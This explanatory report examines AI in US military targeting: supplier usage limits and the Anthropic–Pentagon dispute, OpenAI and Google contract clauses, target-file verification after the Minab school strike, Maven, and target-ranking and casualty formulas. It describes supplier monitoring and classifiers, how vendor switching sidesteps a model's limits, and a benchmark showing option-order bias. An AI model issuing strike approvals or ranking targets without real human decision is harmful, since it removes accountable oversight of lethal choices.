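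| NATO principles, 2021 (policy) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | No specific rule | No specific rule; human responsibility required |
| Australia's system of control, 2019 (statement on weapons) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered in software alone; layered human control of weapons |
| China's 2022 paper (statement on weapons) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered in software alone; opposes a narrow class of weapons |
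| Instrument sought by 42 states (no treaty) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Would require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons |

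## Limits written into contracts with AI companies

Companies that supply AI models can add their own limits to those in law and military policy, usually through a usage policy that lists what the customer agrees not to do with the model. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over two such limits, one on autonomous warfare and the other on mass surveillance of Americans.

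### How a supplier could enforce a limit

The simplest limit is a clause in a contract, but a supplier may never learn that a user on a classified network has broken it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this problem with Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool scored them for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. The company would have had to hear of a breach from someone else before it could enforce its usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". The policy also applied to the military only indirectly, through the partner companies whose platforms carried the model.

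A refusal trained into the model works without any contact with the company. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But a refusal depends on what the model can infer from the request, so trained refusals work better for forbidden subjects than for forbidden uses. A request to rank three vehicles, for example, may not show whether an officer will read the ranking or a program will pass it to an armed drone.

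The company can also keep its own staff and filters between the user and the model, as OpenAI does in its agreement with the Pentagon. The models run only in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The company operates the safety software, including classifiers that it can update to detect forbidden uses. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes the company as adding that security-cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop". This lets OpenAI see much more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. But its staff might see a request to rank targets without seeing how long a colonel spent considering the answer.

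Finally, a supplier can withdraw its service. A company that runs the model in the cloud could in principle cut off access, but Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could only decline to supply the next one. Withdrawal would also stop the permitted uses, including any checks against a no-strike list, along with the forbidden one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

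US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not then treat these limits as a security risk, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

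That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*), so the disagreement was about who could rule those uses out.

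On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The label treats a company as a danger, while the Act treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, using a power Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive defence systems. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed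 Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which meant challenges in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The main steps were:

- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation made under the older statute, section 3252 of Title 10.
- 8 April: the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement security law. Its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reprinted, traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses.
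- 3 June: the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, and Anthropic filed a second petition, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.
- 27 August: Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the statute.
- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported.
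- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, though it had not yet announced a decision. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though Lin set aside the other designation and Hegseth's wider ban on dealing with Anthropic. The Pentagon's move away from Claude has gone further than the litigation. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was also starting to deploy versions of other advanced models tuned for military use.

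The two courts saw the technical risk differently. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that Anthropic could clearly interfere with the model during military operations, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*. By August, Lin wrote, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, so a final win for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms.

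### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI has published part of its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also will not take over other "high-stakes decisions" that those rules require a person to approve.

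The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is narrower than OpenAI's stated red line. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* gives that red line as no use of the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and lists no exceptions. The contract forbids such use only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement, so this part of the clause may add little to existing policy.

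OpenAI has argued that the contract locks in the law as it stood at signing, and the text does cite the January 2023 version of the directive. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, examined the published wording against Supreme Court precedent and concluded that OpenAI's reading appears to be wrong. If they are right, the directive's rewrite, which the president ordered in June, could change what OpenAI's clause forbids without anyone amending the contract.

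Google has not published its contract, so the public wording comes from press reports. The Next Web quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". A phrase in brackets adds that the weapons part includes "target selection". The contract otherwise allows "any lawful government purpose". It gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, and apparently requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

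Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* think the safety wording has no binding force. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). They seem to be right, judging by the reported text, because "should not" is weaker than "will not" and the customer decides what oversight is appropriate.

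### What each clause would forbid in practice

Suppose the staff in the rocket launcher case ask a model to rank the launcher and the two trucks, to draft the approval for the colonel to sign, and to give the approval itself if the colonel is busy. The table applies each company's terms to these requests. The entries are interpretations, and those for Anthropic are based on the court's summary of the company's policy.

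| Output | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked target list that an officer reviews | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drafted approval that a commander signs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approval issued by the model, with a crew releasing the weapon | Unclear | Forbidden if law or Pentagon policy requires a person to approve | Unclear |
| Approval issued by the model, with a weapon attacking by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden if law or Pentagon policy requires human control or approval | Discouraged without "appropriate" oversight |

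All three sets of terms allow the ranked list, whether the officer studies it or only glances at it. Claude's reported use in the Iran war, through the Maven system, was therefore compatible with Anthropic's two prohibitions as long as people made the decisions. The reference to "target selection" in Google's clause probably covers only selection by an autonomous weapon, because it appears in brackets after "autonomous weapons".

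Approvals issued by a model are harder to classify. "Lethal autonomous warfare" clearly describes a model approving an attack that a drone then carries out. It fits less well if a human crew releases the weapon on the model's order, even though no one with engagement authority has made the decision. OpenAI's wording handles this case best because it refers to decisions as well as weapons, but it has an effect only if some rule requires a person's approval. The 2018 targeting doctrine reserves approval of the target list for the commander or a delegate, but the Pentagon could change that rule or argue that doctrine is not "policy" because commanders may sometimes depart from it.

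### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) made a practical argument for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

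This argument is convincing against any arrangement in which a company rules on individual attacks. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for exceptions to a red line. A colonel with minutes to stop a rocket launcher could not work that way, and a company executive has neither the authority to order an attack nor a commander's accountability. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. A general limit agreed in advance is easier to defend because the Pentagon knows about it before buying and can plan around it. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

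The appeal to law is also weaker than it sounds, because Congress has enacted few rules on decision-support systems. The word "lawful" therefore leaves much to policies that the Pentagon writes and can change.

Companies answer that they know where their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives technical reasons to take this argument seriously. A targeting model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, and neither the operators nor the system can be relied on to detect the errors.

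But a supplier knows only part of what matters. The Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests on each model, and only the military sees how its staff use it. A limit based on unreliability should also end once tests show that the model has become reliable. Anthropic gave a further reason that better test results would not change, telling the Pentagon that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A supplier's technical knowledge is a strong reason to make it disclose known failures, but a weaker reason to give it the final word. S. 4656 would require some such disclosure.

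Congress could set the limits instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive click, but it is far too short to check whether the launcher has moved. The proposal would also require suppliers to document known failure modes before winning a contract, which would help the staff who rely on a ranked list.

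### Buying from several suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the list grew to eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. *Drawing the Line* argues that using several suppliers also makes it hard for any one company to enforce its own usage policy.

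If one company forbids a use and another allows it, the Pentagon can send that task to the second company and keep the first for everything else. The stricter company loses business, and the use it forbade still goes ahead. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

Technical design can also make switching easier. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, is building infrastructure that lets it swap models regardless of vendor or country of origin. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said these could include an open-source Chinese model. If the military runs such a model on its own computers, the developer has no staff or filters in place and no service to withdraw.

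Switching models still takes time. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, and a replacement needs fresh testing because it may answer the same prompts differently. The Pentagon also told the appeals court that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), but that argument is weaker if the military can switch to other models it has already tested.

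Suppliers could resist this pressure if they all insisted on the same enforceable terms. Google and OpenAI say they share Anthropic's red lines, yet each signed a contract with weaker wording. A condition in statute or in the Pentagon's standard contract would apply to every supplier's model, but since January the Pentagon's standard condition has been "any lawful use".

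## Building the target file and checking that it is current

A commander who approves an attack relies on the target file, the electronic folder that analysts keep on each possible target. If the file is wrong, a missile can hit a school even when the right person approved the attack within the right limits. This happened in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. US forces were using AI software to prepare targets at the time, and accounts differ on how much it contributed to the mistake.

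### What the file should contain

The file should show the decision-maker what the object is, what people use it for, exactly where it is and which civilians are nearby. Identity and use need separate entries because an object's legal protection depends on its present use, and an analyst may correctly identify a building as a former barracks but miss that it is now a clinic.

Each fact also needs a source and a date. The date should be the day someone observed the fact, because a file that an officer reviewed last week may rest on a ten-year-old photograph. The file should also state what nobody knows. For the rocket launcher beside the warehouse, a short version might look like this:

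| Question | Entry | Source and date | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Truck-mounted rocket launcher | Drone film, 14:10 today, confirmed by an analyst | Whether it is a decoy |
| What is it used for? | Fired rockets this morning | Radar track, 09:30 today | Whether it is still loaded |
| Where is it? | Beside the warehouse | Drone film, 14:10 today | Whether it has moved since |
| Who is nearby? | About four people in the warehouse | Heat image, 14:05 today | Who they are, and whether others are in the basement |
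| Are there protected sites? | Clinic 300 metres away | No-strike list, entry checked in March | Whether the clinic now uses other buildings |

The last column is the easiest to lose when someone shortens the file for a busy colonel.

The duty to verify targets also bound US forces in Iran under the customary laws of war, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out.

### What AI does with the file

AI systems do four main jobs here, and each can fail in its own way.

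The first is detecting objects in imagery. A model trained on labelled pictures marks vehicles, buildings or changes between two photographs. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put the accuracy of the Maven Smart System at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to describe current models, but the weakness remains. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a model trained on European or winter scenes but used to find tanks in a desert. Such a model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so the score will not always reveal the error.

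Software also links records, such as a satellite image, an intercepted call and a database entry about the same compound. An analyst who knows the area may notice a wrong link, but a missing link is harder to notice because a record in an unconnected system produces no error message.

Language models can condense a long report into a paragraph in seconds, but the paragraph may omit a date or a caveat. For example, "naval compound, part possibly converted to civilian use" can become "naval compound", and an analyst will discover the omission only by reading the original.

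Finally, software can flag contradictions, such as a building labelled as a barracks that appears on a public map as a school. Of the software's tasks, this could protect civilians the most. When it fails, it typically raises no flag, which users may mistake for a passed check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people may check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

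### Maven and the claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

Maven is the best-known US system of this kind. It brings satellite images, radar and other reports into one program, where staff can plan an attack by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can also suggest targets and help rank them. After a person approves an attack, the US Army's version automatically sends the target details and firing orders to artillery units. This prevents typing errors but also removes a point at which someone might notice a mistake.

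The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite imagery, said it had 20,000 active users.

Its most quoted result is that in 2022 a team of 20 in the same corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory publicised the comparison after a joint study in 2024.

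The comparison measures staff numbers, not the error rate of the files or the number of civilians harmed. It concerns the Army's artillery and missile attacks, which take less coordination than attacks by aircraft. It also spans 19 years in which communications, databases and imagery improved, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to AI. Some of the 2,000 staff presumably spent their time rechecking old information. If the smaller team did less of this, part of the saving came from reducing a safeguard.

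The gain may still be real. A small team with a shared, current picture may make fewer mistakes than a large one passing spreadsheets around. Showing this would require a different test, with both teams working on the same files and an independent group counting the errors.

### How one old entry can look like two sources

Agreement among several sources should make an analyst more confident only if the sources are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a building is military. Two sources then describe it as military, and each is nine times as likely to give this description of a military building as of a civilian one.

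The rule for combining such evidence is to multiply:

*final odds = starting odds × weight of the first source × extra weight of the second*

If the sources are independent, the odds that the building is military are 1 × 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, and the chance that it is civilian is 1 in 82, about 1.2%. If both sources copied one old database entry, the second would have reported "military" whatever the building was, so it adds no evidence and its weight is 1. The odds are then 1 × 9 × 1, or 9 to 1, and the chance that the building is civilian is 1 in 10. In 1,000 files like this, about 100 of the buildings would be civilian, but an analyst who treated the sources as independent would expect about 12.

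False confirmation can also hide the significance of a real warning. Suppose a new image shows what looks like a playground, and this is 20 times as likely at a civilian building as at a military one. An analyst who started from the correct odds of 9 to 1 that the building is military should now put the chance at 9 in 29, or 31%. An analyst who started from the inflated odds of 81 to 1 would put it at 81 in 101, or 80%. A 31% chance ought to stop an attack, but a hurried staff might accept 80%.

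Software that joins records can make it more common to count one observation several times. A database entry, a briefing slide copied from it and a model's summary of the slide may all appear in one file as separate support. To prevent this, the system has to trace each statement back to the original observation and count the observations. It also must not count a review as new evidence when an officer has only reread an old entry and confirmed it.

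### What is known about the strike on Minab

On the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and revised the figure to 156 in April. Staff had just closed the school because the war had begun, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. According to a Red Crescent doctor quoted in the Airwars record, teachers moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first missile, and the second missile hit that room.

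The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post (2026) found that there was an outdoor play area by 2017 and that new walls cut off a neighbouring clinic in 2022. Reuters (2026) confirmed from archived copies that the school also had a website.

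The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. In March, officials told The New York Times and NPR that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran, but in July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible. The Associated Press (2026) noted that month that his administration had still not directly accepted blame.

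Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* reports that a UN inquiry has said the strike may have been a war crime. Whether it was would depend largely on what the people who approved it knew or ignored.

### What officials told the press

Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts are mostly consistent, but the Pentagon has not published evidence to confirm them.

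In the earliest accounts, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had coded the school as a military target. Officers are supposed to check older entries against fresh imagery, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

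A later Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, traced the error further back. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

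In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and prompted users to verify the information again.

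Bloomberg's investigation in September also described the roles of AI and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline goes too far, since the officials described AI as one of several causes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. The command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

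### What Palantir and Anthropic said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven to re-examine intelligence and, in its words, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". These additions suggest that a useful check was technically possible and that Maven had lacked it, though they do not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

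Claude was part of Maven during the campaign. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets in Iran, and that a human made the final decision. Amnesty International USA criticised this answer as shifting the blame. But it is plausible that Amodei did not know, because Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users asked the model. His answer therefore does not show whether Claude was used to select targets.

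Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents. The difference between identifying points of interest and suggesting targets may be small in practice, since an officer can turn a point of interest into a target. Grok, Elon Musk's model, was also used in Maven for operations against Iran, according to a US government legal brief reported in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

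No public evidence shows that any language model proposed the school as a target. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades. In that case, a person had labelled the site as military long before these models existed.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept it. In May its commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen. A US official answered that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay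 came from failures going back years.

Members of Congress demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 24 July Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until at least 3 November.

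### Failures of data, software and procedure

The first failure was in the data. The database held a wrong label, and the correction was in a tool that did not feed into it. This kind of failure can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency, and US aircraft bombed it, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

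It is less certain that the software failed. If Maven received only the old label, it had no information that contradicted that label. If it also received recent imagery or could search public sources, a comparison might have revealed the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process much more information than human reviewers. But a faster system working from the old database would have repeated the error sooner, so the argument holds only for a system that someone has connected to the right information and set up to look for contradictions.

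Palantir, which supplied Maven, did not consider itself responsible for finding faults in the intelligence, but some Central Command staff relied on Maven to find them. A unit can prevent this misunderstanding by recording which person or program performs each check.

If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite a warning, so the most serious failure seems to have been in procedure. Even without the warning, they could have asked the intelligence agencies for vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The repeated reviews also gave false assurance. Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. Such reviews add little if each reviewer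 starts from the same entry.

### Checks that would catch an old or copied entry

A file should have an age limit for each kind of fact. The position of a truck may be useless after ten minutes, while the use of a building might need checking every few months and again shortly before an attack. When a fact expires, the software should mark the target as unverified and keep it off the list for approval. A commander may have good reason to override this, but should have to give a name and a reason for each target. Letting commanders dismiss thousands of warnings with one click would recreate the problem that CNN described.

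Age limits are not enough on their own. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. According to Erfan's summary, a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are correct, even the old imagery may have shown a school. Someone therefore has to re-examine the image, preferably without seeing the existing label, and record what the building appears to be.

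A second check requires at least two independent observations for any building that civilians might use. The file should show where each observation came from, and the software should merge entries that share an origin. If there is only one independent observation, the commander should see "one source" rather than a list of five documents that repeat it.

No-strike lists need the same care as target lists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staff working from separate copies of spreadsheets and slides, so a target moved to the no-strike list at one headquarters may remain on another's target list. A shared database with dated versions would help. But a building's absence from the no-strike list shows only that nobody has added it. A program should also compare targets with public maps, business listings and school websites, and send any mismatch to an analyst. Public sources can be wrong,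 and an enemy could plant a false entry to protect a real base, so the analyst should investigate a mismatch before removing the target.

The approval screen should also state the gaps in the target file. A note such as "No image since 2019; one analyst reported possible civilian use; not resolved" takes seconds to read. A language model could draft the note, but the unit should test the model by planting old dates and contradictory notes in practice files and counting how many reach the commander.

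Lack of time is a weak reason to skip these checks on fixed sites, even for a force that plans to strike 1,000 targets in a day. Analysts had years to correct the entry for Minab, and staff would normally have looked at a planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti. If a force cannot recheck every site in time, it can start with buildings close to homes, schools and clinics, and postpone attacks on any site it has not rechecked.

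### CSET's case for uses beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that systems like Maven could bring similar savings to other military work. Their July 2026 study proposes two uses, but no complete system exists yet for either.

Maven could help supply ammunition to artillery units. Faster targeting uses up shells faster, and planners still collect stock figures by phone, email and chat, from reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets. If it also held current stocks, vehicles and routes, it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date for an officer to review and send.

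Planning air attacks takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights. The target list closes 36 hours before those flights, because adding a target late can mean reassigning aircraft, crews, weapons and refuelling tankers throughout the plan. Delivery companies solve similar scheduling problems every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could produce a schedule in minutes, and that people could review it in a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. They do not expect the software to match weapons to targets reliably, and would leave that to experienced planners.

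The main obstacle in both cases is getting access to data that individual units keep in their own spreadsheets and slides. A scheduling program might find two aircraft and two pilots for a mission without any record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile. The squadron would probably notice an unqualified pilot before take-off, but the people inside a wrongly labelled building have no chance to correct the target file.

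These uses carry less risk than choosing targets, but they still affect authorisation. If planners can add a target a few hours before the aircraft leave, analysts have less time to check its file. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staff could use the time saved to review plans. A commander could keep some of that time for review by basing the deadline for adding a target on when analysts last verified its file, rather than on how quickly the software can rearrange the flights.

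## Ranking targets, estimating harm and simulating outcomes

With a complete and current target file, staff still have to decide which target to attack first, estimate how many civilians an attack might kill and predict how the enemy might respond. They use ranked lists, collateral damage estimates and simulated courses of action, and software can produce parts of each in seconds. All three depend on value judgments that someone made earlier, often while configuring the software, and the commander may never see those judgments.

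### Ranked target lists

In March 2026 a Defense Department official told MIT Technology Review that the US military might use generative AI to rank lists of targets and recommend which to strike first (extract in Genetic Literacy Project, *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions*, 2026). In the possible use the official described, staff would enter a list of possible targets into a system that the Pentagon is fielding for classified work, and people would vet the recommendations. Maven could already help to rank targets, so the change would be using a chatbot to do it.

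A conventional ranking program starts from the target files, the commander's priorities and often the weapons available. It then gives each target a score. A very simple version might be:

*score = military value × chance that the file is right − harm weight × expected civilian deaths*

Suppose staff give the rocket launcher a military value of 10 and a supply truck a value of 5, and think each file has a 90% chance of being right. They expect two deaths in the warehouse beside the launcher and none near the truck. With a harm weight of 1, the launcher scores (10 × 0.9) − (2 × 1) = 7 and the truck scores 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the launcher ranks first. With a harm weight of 3, the launcher's score falls to 9 − (2 × 3) = 3 and the truck ranks first. The order changes when the weight passes 2.25. An officer who sees only the list cannot tell which weight the program used.

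The formula also scores each target separately. If an enemy has two bridges over a river, destroying one may achieve little until the other is destroyed too, but separate scores do not show this.

A language model has no harm weight that staff can inspect. It reads the files and an instruction, then writes a ranking with reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the ranking. Its answer can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which options are listed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions on nuclear policy to eight models and shuffled the options each time. On arms control questions, which had two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose whichever was listed second 65% of the time. Most of the other effects of option order were much smaller.

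Staff can check for this by shuffling the target list and running the model ten times. A launcher that comes first in nine runs has a fairly stable rank, but a truck that moves between second and fifteenth has no meaningful rank. The screen should show this spread, any near ties, and the settings that would change the order.

A ranking of targets influences people's decisions about what to shoot. If staff have time to review only 50 of 400 targets, they will probably start at the top. This influence remains even if, as Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on 11 March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco).

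### Collateral damage estimates

The US method for estimating civilian harm is older than current AI. Military lawyers and planners were already learning it from briefings such as the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009). A later instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), builds the method around five basic questions. In substance, they are:

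1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the aim?
4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

Software can help a great deal with the second and third questions by measuring distances and comparing weapons. Only the fourth is answered with a number of people. The fifth is the proportionality judgment.

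A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the materials that students use. They include a casualty worksheet, a worksheet for analysing aimpoints, imagery software and tables of "collateral effects radii", the distances within which each weapon may cause unintended harm. A simplified casualty calculation multiplies three quantities:

*expected deaths = people per 100 square metres × floor area in hundreds of square metres × share of occupants likely to die*

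If a 400-square-metre warehouse holds one person per 100 square metres and an attack is likely to kill half the occupants, the estimated number of deaths is 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2. If displaced families have moved in and there are three people per 100 square metres, the same attack would kill about six. Most of the error in such estimates comes from the assumptions about who is inside.

Some of the assumptions behind a casualty estimate are value judgments. Someone has to decide whether the total includes injuries, passers-by and later deaths from a damaged water supply, and whether to count an unidentified adult as a civilian. A commander who sees "expected deaths: 2" cannot tell from that figure what was decided.

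AI can update the assumptions, for instance by counting people in recent drone footage, or predict harm from the results of earlier strikes. But if assessment teams miss deaths, such as those of people buried under rubble, a model trained on their reports will predict too few deaths and still appear accurate when staff check its predictions against those reports. Independent casualty records would be a better test.

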